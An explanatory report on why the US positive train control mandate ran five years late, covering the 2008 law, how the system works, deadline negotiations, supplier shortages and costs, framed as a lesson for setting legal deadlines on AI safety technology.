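# Why mandated train control in the United States ran late, and what that teaches about legal deadlines for AI safety technology

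## What is positive train control, and what did the 2008 law require?

Positive train control (PTC) automatically slows or stops a train to prevent four kinds of accident named in United States law. In October 2008 Congress ordered railroads to install it on much of the national network by 31 December 2015. On 29 December 2020 the Federal Railroad Administration (FRA), which writes and enforces rail safety rules, announced that PTC was operating on all 57,536 route miles where it was required. That was almost five years after the original deadline.

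The accident that pushed the law through happened on 12 September 2008 near Chatsworth, in Los Angeles. A Metrolink commuter train passed a red signal and hit a Union Pacific freight train head-on. The collision drove the commuter locomotive about 52 feet into the coach behind it. Twenty-five people died, including the commuter train's engineer (train driver), and emergency services took 102 injured passengers to hospital. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents, found in *Collision of Metrolink Train 111 with Union Pacific Train LOF65-12* that the engineer had missed the signal while texting. It named the lack of PTC as a contributing cause, because PTC would have stopped the train before the signal. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Positive Train Control (PTC)* (2018), a briefing for members of Congress, the line had no automatic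 stop and no signal display in the cab, so the train would stop at a red signal only if the engineer saw it and braked.

The President signed the Rail Safety Improvement Act on 16 October 2008, 34 days after the Chatsworth collision. The collision sped up a process that was already under way. The NTSB had been pressing for automatic train control since 1970, and put it on its first list of most wanted safety improvements in 1990. In 2005 a switch left in the wrong position sent a train carrying chlorine into a parked train, and the gas killed nine people and forced 5,400 from their homes. That accident helped prompt a 2007 bill that would have required PTC in some circumstances.

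### How the system stops a train

Most of the required track uses a version of PTC called the Interoperable Electronic Train Management System, which all the largest freight railroads chose. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency, described how the system works in *Positive Train Control* (2015).

Before the train leaves, a central computer called the back office server sends the locomotive a database of the track, the speed restrictions in force and the train's movement authority, which is its permission to occupy a particular stretch of line. Once the train is moving, the locomotive's own computer finds its position by GPS and checks that position against the data from the back office. It also receives radio messages from wayside units, the equipment beside the track that reports what each signal is showing and which way each switch is set. (A switch is the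 movable section of rail that sends a train onto one track or another.)

The computer continuously calculates a braking curve from these inputs. The curve gives the highest speed, at each point on the track ahead, from which the train could still stop in time. In the simplest case, a train travelling at speed *v* and slowing at a constant rate *a* needs a distance of *v*²/2*a* to stop. Doubling the speed therefore quadruples the stopping distance, and the highest safe speed at a distance *d* from the stopping point is √(2*ad*). The calculation for a real train has to allow for more factors, including the train's weight, the gradient, the curvature of the track and the settings of the locomotive's controls, according to the Transportation Safety Board of Canada's *Positive train control system* (2026). The Congressional Research Service adds wheel grip, brake wear and how weight is distributed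 along the train, and puts the braking distance of a large freight train at up to several miles.

If the train comes too close to the curve, a screen in the cab warns the engineer, who keeps control of the train by braking in time. Otherwise the system brakes automatically at normal service strength, which railroads call a penalty brake application. If that is not enough, the system can escalate to an emergency application. The crew cannot cancel either one, and the brakes do not release until the train has stopped completely. According to GAO, a PTC system could have alerted the engineer at Chatsworth to the red signal and then stopped the train before it reached the signal.

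GAO counted more than 20 major components in positive train control. The locomotive needs a computer, a display, GPS sensors and a data radio. The trackside needs wayside units and monitors that detect the position of switches. A radio network with its own base stations links the locomotive and trackside equipment, and a back office has to connect to the dispatching systems that each railroad already had. Amtrak, the national passenger railroad, uses a different system on its line between Boston and Washington, in which transponders fixed to the track give the train its location.

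PTC also depends on older equipment, because most versions are overlays that enforce the existing signals rather than replace them. If a track circuit fails to detect a train, the signal behind that train may show a clear line, and PTC will not necessarily stop a second train from running into the first. FRA gives this example in its *Information Guide on Positive Train Control in 49 CFR Part 236* (2022).

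### The four kinds of accident

The 2008 Act, printed in the U.S. Code as *Implementation of positive train control systems* (2008), defines positive train control (PTC) by the accidents it must prevent. The table, drawn from the Federal Railroad Administration (FRA) guide, pairs each type of accident with the action FRA's rules require and a case that PTC can still fail to prevent.

| Accident in the law | What PTC has to do | What can still happen |
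|---|---|---|
| Collision between trains | Stop the train, or in some cases hold it to restricted speed | A slow rear-end collision after a train passes a red signal with permission |
| Derailment from excess speed | Enforce permanent limits, temporary limits and limits over switches | A train takes a switch too fast where the switch's own limit is below restricted speed |
| Train entering a work zone | Stop the train at the edge of the zone unless it has permission to enter | Workers stand outside the zone, or request a zone on the wrong track |
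| Train running through a wrongly set switch | Stop the train or hold it to restricted speed, depending on the signalling | A slow derailment at the switch |

Restricted speed explains most of the right-hand column. It means a speed that lets the crew stop within half the distance they can see, and never more than 20 miles per hour. PTC can enforce the 20 mph limit, or a lower one set by the railroad's rules, but it cannot measure how far the crew can see on a foggy curve.

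A much larger gap lies outside the four categories. Most people who die on American railroads are trespassers on the track or are in vehicles at road crossings, and the Act did not require PTC to protect either group. The Congressional Research Service counted 7,695 rail-related deaths over the ten years to February 2016. Trespassers made up 58% of them, crossing accidents 37%, and passengers 1%, or 75 people, not all of whom died in collisions or derailments. The pattern has held since PTC came into full operation. The National Safety Council's *Railroad Deaths and Injuries* reports 954 deaths in 2024, including 663 trespassers and two train passengers. Congress was aiming at rare accidents that can kill dozens of people at once or release toxic gas over a town, so the annual total of rail deaths is a poor measure of whether PTC works.

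### Which railroads and which track

The Act covered every Class I railroad and every operator of regular intercity or commuter passenger trains. Class I railroads are the largest freight companies by revenue; in 2015, seven companies met the threshold of $467 million a year. Smaller freight railroads (Class II and III) came under the mandate mainly where passenger trains used their track. Some others had to equip their locomotives because they ran on a larger railroad's PTC line. When FRA announced completion in December 2020, it counted 41 railroads subject to the law: the seven Class I companies, Amtrak, 28 commuter railroads and five other freight railroads.

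The duty applied only to main lines with regular passenger service and main lines that carried materials poisonous to inhale, such as chlorine. For freight, a main line meant one carrying at least 5 million gross tons of traffic a year. The Congressional Research Service estimated that the law covered about 70,000 miles when the President signed it. Coverage later shrank, partly because a 2012 FRA rule change excluded lines that would carry neither passengers nor those materials by the end of 2015. In 2020, the law covered 57,536 route miles, about 41% of the national network.

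American railroads often run trains on each other's track. The company that controls a line is its host, and a company that runs trains over another's line is a tenant. Virginia Railway Express, a commuter railroad, had no track of its own to equip with PTC in 2015 and ran its trains over three hosts' lines. Because of this sharing, the Act required interoperability, meaning that a tenant's locomotive had to respond to the host's PTC system and cross from one company's track to another's without interruption.

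Beyond that, Congress left the engineering to others. The U.S. Code text does not mention GPS, transponders or radio frequencies. Congress required the Secretary of Transportation to specify the "essential functionalities" of PTC by regulation, and it barred any system from revenue service (ordinary paid traffic) until the Secretary had certified it. Each host could choose its own technology, provided its tenants could use it. Railroads ended up with five different certified systems.

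The Secretary delegates powers over rail safety to FRA, according to a U.S. Senate report (2008). FRA wrote the PTC rules, reviewed the railroads' plans, certified their systems and could fine companies that failed to comply. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) licenses radio spectrum and reviews the antenna structures that use it, so railroads also needed its approval before their trains could communicate with trackside equipment. The NTSB could investigate accidents and recommend PTC, as it had for decades, but could not order it. GAO had no power over the railroads, but it audited the rollout and reported to Congress. Its reports are among the best evidence of how the work went.

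### From the law to full operation

In October 2015, two months before the deadline, Congress moved it to the end of 2018 and gave railroads that met set conditions up to two more years. Only four host railroads reported finishing by the end of 2018, according to an archived FRA page, *Positive Train Control (PTC)*. Two commuter railroads that ran only as tenants were already operating with PTC, and all the others qualified for more time.

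| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 September 2008 | Chatsworth collision |
| 16 October 2008 | The Rail Safety Improvement Act becomes law |
| 15 January 2010 | FRA publishes its PTC rules |
| 16 April 2010 | Railroads' implementation plans fall due |
| 4 September 2015 | GAO reports that 20 of 29 railroads interviewed expect to finish one to five years late |
| 29 October 2015 | Congress extends the deadline |
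| 31 December 2015 | Original deadline |
| 31 December 2018 | New general deadline |
| 29 December 2020 | FRA announces PTC in operation on all required track |
| 31 December 2020 | Last date the law allows for any railroad |

### Technology mandates and other legal duties

The PTC requirement is a technology mandate, which is a legal duty to install or use a particular kind of technical system. Legislators who want safer railroads or safer AI could impose other kinds of duties instead.

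Safety rules can require a result and let the company decide how to achieve it. In a presentation on regulatory design, the legal scholar Cary Coglianese gives the example "Avoid a transportation accident." Rules can also require a process, in which a company has to study its own risks and plan how to manage them. The 2008 Act did this alongside the PTC mandate by requiring certain railroads to set up risk reduction programs and write ten-year plans for adopting new safety technology. These duties are in the section of the U.S. Code next to the PTC mandate. A third kind of rule requires disclosure. Under the 2015 amendments, now part of the U.S. Code's *Implementation of positive train control systems*, railroads had to report their PTC progress every year, and the government had to publish those reports within 60 days.

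FRA calls its PTC rules "performance-based", meaning that it specifies what a PTC system has to do and lets the railroad decide how to build it. The term can suggest a duty of result, but its use varies. The National Academies' *Performance-Based Safety Regulation* notes that people apply it both to rules that set outcomes and to rules that require management systems. FRA's rules gave railroads some freedom over design, but not over whether to install PTC. A railroad that could have prevented the same accidents by putting a second person in the cab would still have broken the law if it had not installed PTC. Every railroad had to obtain a working system of a specified kind by a fixed date, and that requirement is what matters for judging the deadline.

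Some scholars would avoid such mandates for AI. According to the Society for Risk Analysis' *The Future of AI Regulation* (2025), Coglianese and Crum's *Leashes, not guardrails* (2025) argues that AI is too varied for fixed rules and calls for process duties instead. This objection is strongest against a single rule for every use of AI. It is weaker against a narrow requirement, such as making the few companies that train the most capable models install a particular monitoring system. A legislature can also impose both kinds of duty at once, as Congress did for the railroads.

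A narrow requirement like that would still need a deadline. The rail case can help show whether what delayed PTC by five years would also delay AI developers, and how a legislature could write a deadline that developers can meet and regulators can enforce.

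## Was the 2015 deadline ever achievable?

A few small railroads came close to meeting the 2015 deadline, but the national freight network probably could not have met it from where it stood in October 2008. Although several railroads had tested their own train control systems by then, nobody had built one that every railroad's locomotives could use, as the law required. Critics fairly complain that the railroads had done little by 2008 despite knowing for decades what safety investigators wanted, but the remaining work would have taken just as long.

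### Train control before 2008

Automatic braking was decades old by the time of the mandate. In 1922 the Interstate Commerce Commission, which then regulated rail safety, ordered 49 railroads to install automatic train stop or automatic train control devices on about 5,000 miles of track, according to the Congressional Research Service. A second order in 1947 covered lines where trains ran at 80 miles per hour or more. Railroads could also satisfy that order with cab signals, which repeat the trackside signal on a display in front of the engineer.

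These devices did much less than PTC. An automatic train stop applied the brakes when the engineer failed to acknowledge a signal, but an engineer who acknowledged it and then forgot to slow down could still run past a red light.

In 1969 a commuter train collided with a work crew's train at Darien, Connecticut. Accounts of the NTSB's long campaign for train control usually start with its recommendation the following year, which only asked FRA to "study the feasibility" of requiring automatic control where passenger trains had to meet other trains. In 1997, after investigating a collision in Silver Spring, Maryland, that killed eight commuter passengers, the board asked FRA to require a system for keeping trains apart on all track that commuter and intercity passenger trains used. FRA answered in 1998 that the existing technology was expensive, and that the solution was cheaper technology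 and joint action by freight and passenger companies.

Freight railroads began testing something closer to PTC in the 1980s. Burlington Northern ran a system on 250 miles of track in Minnesota's iron-mining region from 1987 to 1992, according to Inside GNSS's *Positive Train Control Postponed* (2015). Amtrak's transponder system was in service on part of the line between Boston and Washington from about 2000. In 2005 FRA issued a rule that set out how railroads could get approval for computer-based train control but did not require them to install it.

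By 2007 Burlington Northern's successor, BNSF, had tested a newer system in Illinois and received FRA's approval to use it elsewhere on its network. Edward Hamberger, head of the Association of American Railroads, told senators about it that May in *Statement of Edward R. Hamberger* (2007). CSX, Norfolk Southern and Union Pacific were each testing a different system, so the four largest freight railroads had four separate designs shortly before a law that would require their locomotives to run on each other's track.

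### How Congress arrived at 2015

The House of Representatives passed a bill in October 2007 with a deadline at the end of 2014, which the Secretary of Transportation could extend by up to 24 months. The George W. Bush administration opposed the bill in its *Statement of Administration Policy* (2007) and wanted railroads to adopt PTC technologies as they became "market-ready, not before based on an arbitrary deadline."

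The railroads objected even to a later deadline. In July 2007 Hamberger told the Senate that a rigid 2018 deadline was inappropriate because companies were still comparing systems. He proposed that railroads give FRA an implementation plan within 12 months, after which "perhaps" the government could set a firmer timetable. The Senate's *Railroad Safety Enhancement Act of 2008*, which passed in August 2008, kept the 2018 date but applied it only to railroads that had scheduled PTC in their own technology plans.

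The Chatsworth collision came six weeks later. On 23 September 2008, eleven days after the crash, House and Senate negotiators agreed on a 2015 deadline. *Accord reached on rail bill*, in the Los Angeles Times, reported that Senator Dianne Feinstein of California was disappointed. She had wanted a 2012 deadline for at least the most dangerous single-track lines that carried both passengers and freight. Rail officials told her at a briefing the same day that the most advanced technology could not yet work dependably in Southern California's mix of traffic.

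The railroads had lobbied against any mandate, but they accepted the one with a 2015 deadline. In Progressive Railroading's *Congress reaches compromise agreement on rail safety reauthorization bill* (2008), the United Transportation Union, which represented rail workers, attributed this to a rival bill from California senators Dianne Feinstein and Barbara Boxer that would have covered most rail routes, starting as early as 2012. Mike Noland, who ran a commuter railroad in Indiana, later told HuffPost that the industry had warned Congress it would need until 2018, and that companies saw 2015 as an "artificial date."

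Congress chose a date between those in the two bills, which the legislative summary *House Amendment to the Senate Amendment to H.R. 2095* (2008) compares, but it dropped the flexibility in both. Under the final Act, the Secretary could not grant more time, and railroads could not avoid the deadline by leaving PTC out of their plans. The Act's deadline was a year later than the House bill's, but under the House bill the Secretary could have given a railroad in difficulty until the end of 2016, a year longer than the Act allowed.

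The freight railroads publicly promised to do everything they could. In a statement printed in AJOT's *Freight railroads commend congressional leadership on rail safety bill*, they called the deadline "aggressive" and said the remaining work would challenge "both the supply industry and the railroads."

### What the railroads still had to develop

The industry's main defence was that PTC did not exist as a product. "There were no companies doing it," Noland told HuffPost, and a spokesman for the freight railroads said the technology "had to be developed from scratch." The second statement goes too far, because BNSF had an approved system. FRA gave Congress a more careful account in 2012, which GAO later repeated. It said that some components already existed in some form, but nobody had designed or tested any of them for PTC, or for working with so many others. Many of the more than 20 major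 components were first-generation technology.

The back office server caused the longest delay. It connects to different systems at every company, so even a finished server has to be adapted to each railroad. In 2013 the freight railroads expected a final version in 2014, but in September 2015 the server was still in final testing, and their association expected it late that year. That would have left the railroads only weeks before the deadline to install the server, test it with everything else and obtain certification. Of the 29 railroads that GAO interviewed in 2015, 21 said that developing components was or might become an obstacle.

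The railroads also had less time than the deadline suggested. Congress allowed a little over seven years, but FRA did not publish its detailed rules until January 2010, and it took nearly 18 months to approve the railroads' development plans. The companies could work in the meantime, but they did not know whether FRA would accept their designs.

Freight railroads would have missed the deadline even if the software had been ready, because they were equipping locomotives too slowly. According to association figures in GAO's report, they had fully or partly equipped 2,623 locomotives in 2011 and 13,110 by the end of 2014, or about 3,500 more a year. At that pace, the remaining 9,936 would have taken until late 2017. This estimate is optimistic because it counts partly equipped locomotives as done.

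### Why one defect could set back the whole system

Engineers must first test a PTC system's components together in a laboratory, then in the field. With FRA's permission, the railroad next runs a revenue service demonstration, in which ordinary trains operate under PTC while engineers look for remaining defects. For certification, the railroad must also submit a safety plan showing that the system, as installed, meets its safety objectives. These plans could exceed 5,000 pages, and FRA's rules gave the agency 180 days to decide on each one.

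A defect found late can send engineers back to the laboratory, because the components constantly exchange data and a repair to one may require changes to others. If programmers correct the way the onboard computer reads a temporary speed limit, engineers have to check that the computer still accepts every message from the back office and calculates the braking curve correctly, and that the correction has not introduced a new fault. In *Why did it take so long to roll out PTC?* (DeFeo, 2019), Allan Rutter, a former head of FRA, makes the point that a system meant to prevent accidents must not introduce new causes of accidents.

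In the year before GAO's September 2015 report, laboratory tests found two safety-critical defects in the onboard software. Both led to the suspension of revenue service demonstrations, in which the same software controlled trains carrying passengers or freight. Stopping was the safe choice, but it meant that a single defect could halt progress at several railroads at once.

Some railroads tried to save time by installing hardware before suppliers had finished the software, instead of afterward as they normally would. This risked having to alter equipment already on locomotives and beside the track. One small freight railroad told GAO that it had found thousands of defects in testing and that it was hard to fix them while continuing installation. Three of the four largest freight railroads had similar concerns. GAO had warned in 2013 that this approach carried financial and operational risks,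 and railroads and FRA had told it that poorly tested systems might be unreliable. The deadline encouraged the practice because a railroad that waited for final software was certain to be late.

The freight railroads' spokesman told HuffPost in early 2016 that PTC tests were failing at rates of up to 40%. He did not explain what counted as a failure, and his employer had an interest in stressing the difficulty. GAO's interviews are better evidence, and in them 22 of the 29 railroads named integration and field testing, the most common problem.

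Railroads also had to fit testing and installation around train service. One commuter railroad with a single track and service six days a week could install equipment only on Sundays and in four-hour periods at night.

### Too few suppliers

Only a few companies made the specialized equipment. Industry representatives told GAO that two companies supplied back office servers, two supplied onboard computers and three supplied trackside equipment. These companies also had to provide many of the engineers who could make the parts work together.

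Congress had given about 40 railroads the same date, so they all needed these suppliers at once. The largest freight companies had the biggest orders and, according to some of the smaller railroads, got most of the attention. One small railroad could not get suppliers to return its calls until one of the largest freight companies intervened. Another railroad had to change suppliers because it had trouble getting a back office server. Four commuter and small freight railroads said that scarcity had pushed up prices, and one commuter railroad reported that some costs had tripled.

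A supplier could hire more engineers, but new hires would need time to learn a system that was still changing. The shortage of trained engineers was therefore hardest to fix in the years just before the deadline, when demand was highest.

### Did decades of warnings make a difference?

Senator Richard Blumenthal of Connecticut dismissed the railroads' reasons for delay as "pretty thin excuses," HuffPost reported. He noted that 2020 would be 50 years after the NTSB's first recommendation. The freight companies did have time to develop a common design. Burlington Northern finished its trial 16 years before the mandate, and by 2007 all four of the largest companies thought train control promising enough to test.

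The railroads had little reason to hurry. The NTSB could only recommend PTC, and FRA declined to order it. In 2004 FRA told Congress that PTC would cost more than its direct safety benefits were worth, according to the Congressional Research Service. A railroad that equipped its own locomotives and track would still have shared that track with other companies' unequipped trains. The railroads and the government share the blame for how little was ready in 2008.

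BNSF's experience gives some idea of how much an earlier start would have helped. Its predecessor had run the trial in the 1980s, and FRA had approved BNSF's own system before the mandate. In 2015 BNSF expected to finish in December 2017, at least a year before the other three large freight railroads but two years after the deadline. Its experience seems to have helped, but it had been developing a system for its own trains and could not finish the shared one alone.

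### What the railroads expected in 2015

GAO interviewed 29 railroads between April and September 2015, and their answers are the best test of both arguments. The group was made up of the four largest freight companies, 13 commuter railroads and 12 smaller freight railroads. Five expected PTC to be working on their own track by the end of 2015. Twenty expected to finish one to five years late, and three had no date. The remaining railroad had an exemption because its trains ran at restricted speed.

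The table lists those five first, then the four largest freight railroads and three others from GAO's interviews. The "shared freight system" is the Interoperable Electronic Train Management System.

| Railroad | PTC system | Route miles to equip | Locomotives and cab cars | Expected completion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEPTA (Philadelphia) | Amtrak's transponder system | 240 | 290 | December 2015 |
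| Metrolink (Los Angeles) | Shared freight system | 225 | 109 | December 2015 |
| Caltrain (San Francisco) | Incremental train control | 52 | 67 | December 2015 |
| Portland and Western (Oregon) | Enhanced automatic train control | 10 | 6–8 | December 2015 |
| TriMet (Portland, Oregon) | Enhanced automatic train control | 5 | 33 | December 2015 |
| BNSF | Shared freight system | 11,350 | 6,000 | December 2017 |
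| Union Pacific | Shared freight system | 21,009 | 6,532 | December 2018 |
| CSX | Shared freight system and Amtrak's | 11,067 | 3,900 | December 2020 |
| Norfolk Southern | Shared freight system | 9,560 | 3,400 | December 2020 |
| Long Island Rail Road | Amtrak's transponder system | 314 | 776 | December 2018 |
| Capital Metro (Austin) | Enhanced automatic train control | 32 | 10 | 2018–2019 |
| Terminal Rail of Saint Louis | Shared freight system | 14 | 17 | December 2018 |

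The five railroads had a total of 532 route miles to equip, less than 1% of the total for the railroads in GAO's review. Four of them had avoided the shared freight system, so they did not have to wait for the back office server that was delaying the large freight companies. One of the four gave avoiding the shared system as a reason it expected to be on time. The fifth, Metrolink, used the shared system and had to change suppliers after trouble with the server.

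A small network or a different system was not enough to ensure that a railroad would finish on time. Capital Metro had only ten vehicles to equip and used the same type of system as TriMet, yet it expected to be at least two years late. The Long Island Rail Road used the same system as SEPTA and expected to take three years longer. The Saint Louis railroad had only 14 route miles, but other companies' trains ran on its track and its own trains ran on theirs. Money probably mattered too, since three of the four commuter railroads that expected to be on time had received state or federal help.

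There is little evidence that the railroads exaggerated how late they would be, although they had a motive to. Of the 29, 27 wanted Congress to extend the deadline, and a forecast of 2018 or 2020 supported their case. But the forecasts had been getting later for years, and in 2013 one of the four largest freight railroads still told GAO that it would be on time. Many of the 2015 forecasts also turned out to be too early. More than a dozen of the railroads that GAO interviewed had their own track and expected to finish by the end of 2018, but only four such "host" railroads nationwide reported that they had finished by then. Railroads could by then obtain more time, which may have reduced the urgency.

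### Did the five finish on time?

The five railroads had promised less than full compliance, because their forecasts covered only their own track and some of their trains also ran on track that other companies had not yet equipped. They also needed certification from FRA, which could take up to 180 days to review a final safety plan. A plan that arrived after 4 July 2015 could therefore miss the deadline even if FRA kept to its schedule. By late July only SEPTA and Metrolink had submitted one. Caltrain expected to submit its plan by October, and TriMet and Portland and Western had sent only a draft. In early 2016 HuffPost reported that FRA had received three of the 38 plans it needed, so at most one more had arrived since July. Railroads could run PTC in demonstrations while they waited for certification, which gave passengers some protection.

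Metrolink came closest to visible success. According to HuffPost, it had PTC on roughly 80% of its tracks in early 2016, when most other commuter railroads had installed none. The article is unclear on whether that figure includes freight companies' track that Metrolink used, so Metrolink may have finished its own track. Caltrain's forecast was badly wrong. The railroad cancelled the contract for its system in 2017, switched to the shared freight system and finished in 2020.

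Metrolink's passenger trains shared track with freight trains, and Feinstein had wanted railroads to equip such lines by 2012. Metrolink also had a strong reason to hurry, since the Chatsworth collision had killed its passengers. Yet it still had work to do in 2015, three years after the date Feinstein had wanted.

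## What did the system cost, and who paid?

Railroads expected to spend about $14 billion installing positive train control (PTC), and the largest freight companies paid for most of it themselves. Lack of money did little to delay those companies, but it slowed some commuter and small freight railroads. Most of the federal help for PTC came in the last months before the original deadline or after it.

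### What FRA expected in 2009 and 2010

When FRA proposed its rules in 2009, it estimated more than $10 billion in capital costs and $850 million a year in upkeep, according to the Congressional Research Service. The agency expected about $90 million a year in safety benefits once the system was fully running.

To compare a single payment with yearly ones, economists discount the later sums, because a dollar due in ten years is worth less than a dollar today. A yearly amount *A* over *n* years, at a discount rate *r*, is worth *A* × (1 − (1 + *r*)^−*n*)/*r* today. Over 20 years at 7%, that is 10.59 times the yearly amount. The upkeep then comes to $9.0 billion and the safety benefits to $0.95 billion. If railroads spend the $10 billion of capital on the first day, the total cost is $19.0 billion, or 20 times the benefits. At 3%, later years count for more and the ratio falls to 17.

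*Positive Train Control Systems* (2010), the rule the Federal Railroad Administration (FRA) published that January, gives the agency's final figures. The table compares them with the simple calculation, in billions of dollars.

| | Simple sum, 7% | FRA 2010, 7% | Simple sum, 3% | FRA 2010, 3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equipment and development | 10.0 | 4.1 | 10.0 | 4.8 |
| Upkeep | 9.0 | 5.5 | 12.6 | 8.4 |
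| Total cost | 19.0 | 9.5 | 22.6 | 13.2 |
| Safety benefits | 0.95 | 0.44 | 1.34 | 0.67 |
| Cost divided by benefits | 20 | 22 | 17 | 20 |

The ratios are close, but partly by luck, since FRA's costs and benefits are both roughly half as large. The $10 billion figure probably included upkeep as well as equipment. FRA said in 2010 that its new total, $9.5 billion including upkeep, was lower than the total it had published with the proposal. "More than $10 billion" therefore fits that earlier total much better than it fits the cost of equipment alone.

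Timing explains most of the remaining difference. The simple sum counts upkeep and benefits from the first year, when no railroad had a complete system to maintain. If both began in the seventh year, upkeep would come to about $5.0 billion at a 7% discount rate and benefits to about $0.5 billion, close to FRA's result. FRA had also lowered its estimate of what a preventable accident costs. Its ratios of 22 and 20 are therefore better to use.

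### Could the benefits have been much larger?

FRA valued each death avoided at $6 million. Preventing deaths and injuries made up 70% of the safety benefits it estimated, and preventing property damage made up most of the rest. Even if the value of every death and injury were doubled, the costs would still be about 13 times as large as the benefits.

PTC's safety benefits alone would have covered its cost, at a 7% discount rate, only if it had saved roughly 140 more lives a year than FRA assumed. According to GAO, train accidents killed about 10 people a year between 2003 and 2012, not counting most trespassers and people hit at road crossings.

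FRA based its estimate on past accidents, so it gave little weight to a disaster worse than any on record, such as a large chlorine release in a city center. It also left out some costs that are hard to price, including the effect of a toxic spill on local businesses. These omissions are real, but to close the gap they would have to equal the harm from one disaster every ten years that killed about 1,400 people.

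FRA wrote that the costs "would far exceed the benefits" and that the 2008 Act left it no choice. It had told Congress in 1994 that safety benefits could not justify a mandate, and it held the same view after its later studies.

### How the bill grew

The estimates rose as the work went on. In 2013 the freight railroads' association expected its members to spend about $8 billion, and the commuter railroads' association expected at least $2 billion. GAO reported that by September 2015 the estimates were over $9 billion and over $3.5 billion. In February 2018 FRA's chief counsel told a House subcommittee that the industry would spend more than $14 billion (Reyes 2018, *Oversight of Positive Train Control Implementation in the United States*). Reyes took that number from the freight railroads' association, though others have attributed it to FRA.

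The $14 billion spent on installation was about two and a half times what FRA had expected. FRA's comparable estimate, which covered equipment and development, comes to roughly $5.5 billion before discounting. Some of the increase came from higher prices for scarce parts and engineers, and some came from the deadline. Freight railroads took locomotives out of service twice, once to begin installing equipment and again when the software was ready, and told GAO that this cost more than doing the job once.

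In 2010 FRA warned that a short schedule would mean more overtime and more expensive software development. It could not estimate how much a later deadline would save, but thought the saving would stay within the range of its low-cost estimates. In the final rule, the low estimate was $6.7 billion at a 7% discount rate, about 30% below the main estimate. The high estimate was $16.3 billion.

Upkeep may end up costing more than building the system. Reyes put it at 15% to 20% of the capital cost each year, but gave no source for the percentage. On a capital cost of $14 billion, that is $2.1 billion to $2.8 billion a year, about three times FRA's 2009 figure. If Reyes is right and safety benefits are still $90 million a year, a simple calculation at a 7% discount rate gives total costs of 38 to 46 times the benefits.

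The $14 billion is a forecast made almost three years before the railroads finished, not a final total. Company figures from the same period provide a partial check. According to the Congressional Research Service, Union Pacific had spent $2.3 billion of an expected $2.9 billion by the end of 2016, and CSX had spent $1.8 billion of an expected $2.4 billion.

### The dispute over business benefits

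PTC might also have made railroads more efficient. A computer that tracks every train could pace trains so that they don't hurry to a passing point and then wait there, which saves fuel. It could also fit more trains onto the same track. FRA noted that the Class I railroads spent about $3.5 billion a year on diesel for their main-line trains, and that better pacing could very likely save 5% of it. That is $175 million a year, almost twice the 2009 estimate of the safety benefits.

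FRA thought the combined business benefits could reach $4 billion a year a decade after PTC was fully in place. If that was right, they would reverse the cost-benefit result, since even a quarter of that sum would cover the yearly cost in FRA's 2010 analysis. But FRA left these benefits out of its main totals because it did not know when they would come and thought railroads might get some of them more cheaply from other technology.

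Railroad representatives told Congress that PTC would bring no business benefits. They had an interest in saying so while they were asking for relief from the mandate, but the Congressional Research Service largely agreed about the system they were building. The big savings depended on a more advanced design, in which a control center continuously tracks all trains and directs their movements. Most railroads were instead adding PTC on top of their existing signals, and the Service expected this to bring them little or no business benefit. The one possible exception it saw was that PTC might help them argue for running freight trains with one person in the cab instead of two. FRA proposed a rule in 2016 that would have required two.

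To some extent, then, FRA and the railroads were talking about different systems. The railroads chose the less useful one, which added PTC to existing signals, partly because of the deadline. They told GAO it was the more feasible way to finish by 2015. The advanced design would also have cost more, so a later deadline might not have changed their minds.

### Why a railroad would rather wait

A company deciding whether to invest counts the benefits it will receive itself. In FRA's 2010 analysis, avoiding property damage and train delay, which fall most directly on railroads, accounted for about $120 million of the $440 million in safety benefits at a 7% discount rate. Most of the rest came from preventing deaths and injuries among passengers, crews and people near the track. Railroads bear some of those losses too, because they pay compensation after accidents. But even if railroads had counted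 all the safety benefits as their own, the costs would have been 22 times as large. FRA wrote that the cost of equipping the whole country had remained "untenable in the judgment of those determining allocation of railroad capital."

Waiting also saves money. At a 7% discount rate, putting off a $1 billion purchase for five years reduces its cost in today's money to about $713 million, and the company pays no upkeep in the meantime. One Class I railroad and the freight railroads' association told GAO that a company that switched on PTC before its competitors could be at a disadvantage, because faults in the new system might force it to run fewer trains. A legal deadline gives a company a financial reason not to wait only if missing it costs more than waiting saves.

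This explains why railroads had installed so little by 2008. It is a weaker explanation for what happened after Congress passed the law, because railroads then spent $2.8 billion on PTC by the end of 2012, while suppliers were still developing several major components.

### Which railroads ran short of money

None of the four largest freight railroads named funding as an obstacle when GAO interviewed them in 2015. That does not prove funding was no obstacle, since a profitable company asking Congress for more time would be unlikely to say it could not afford the work. But their spending also suggests they could afford it. American railroads were investing about $15 billion a year in track, structures and equipment, so PTC cost them roughly one year's investment spread over a decade.

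The freight railroads may have recovered some of the money from their customers. Shippers expected them to, and the Chlorine Institute, which represents chlorine producers, expected the railroads to raise prices most for toxic cargo because people saw that cargo as a reason for the mandate.

Most commuter railroads, by contrast, are public bodies funded by fares and by federal, state and local government. The recession that began just before the mandate had cut the state and local money that usually paid for their equipment. Five of the 13 that GAO interviewed named limited resources as a problem, and said that work such as repairing bridges had to come before PTC. One sought bids to design its system, received offers four times its estimate, and had to rewrite its request and start again.

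Even railroads that expected to meet the deadline could struggle with the cost. One commuter railroad spent its whole capital program on PTC, and told GAO that it could keep running safely only because the state paid for other urgent work. Spending on PTC could make a railroad less safe if the money came out of the budget for bridges. FRA had also warned in 1998 that a heavy burden on passenger railroads could lead them to cut services and push travelers onto less safe forms of transport.

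About half of the small freight railroads installing PTC in GAO's review also said that funding was a challenge. One faced a bill of $32 million, equal to ten years of its capital projects. Another, which needed PTC only because a Class I railroad insisted on it, expected to pay as much as it spent on maintenance in a year. The equipment for each locomotive cost around $55,000, which adds little to the price of a new $2 million locomotive, but some small railroads ran used ones worth $75,000.

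It was not always clear who should pay. In 2015, two small railroads were arguing with Amtrak over the cost of equipping track that needed the system only because Amtrak's trains used it. FRA's cost estimates could not resolve such disputes, so the railroads had to negotiate.

The railroads still complained less often about money than about technology. Integration and testing were their most common complaint, and 16 of the 29 said that depending on the schedule of a Class I railroad or Amtrak was or might be an obstacle. A commuter railroad with enough money to equip its trains in 2012 would still have had to wait for its host to equip the track.

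### When federal help arrived

By February 2018 the federal government had provided about $925 million in grants and $1.35 billion in loans for PTC. The table uses the figures Reyes gave the House subcommittee.

| Type of help | Amount | Recipients | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-speed and intercity rail grants | $475 million | Various | From 2009 |
| Railroad safety technology grants | $86 million | Various | From 2009 |
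| Economic stimulus grants | $51 million | Amtrak | From 2009 |
| Annual capital grants | $116 million | Amtrak | Total by November 2017 |
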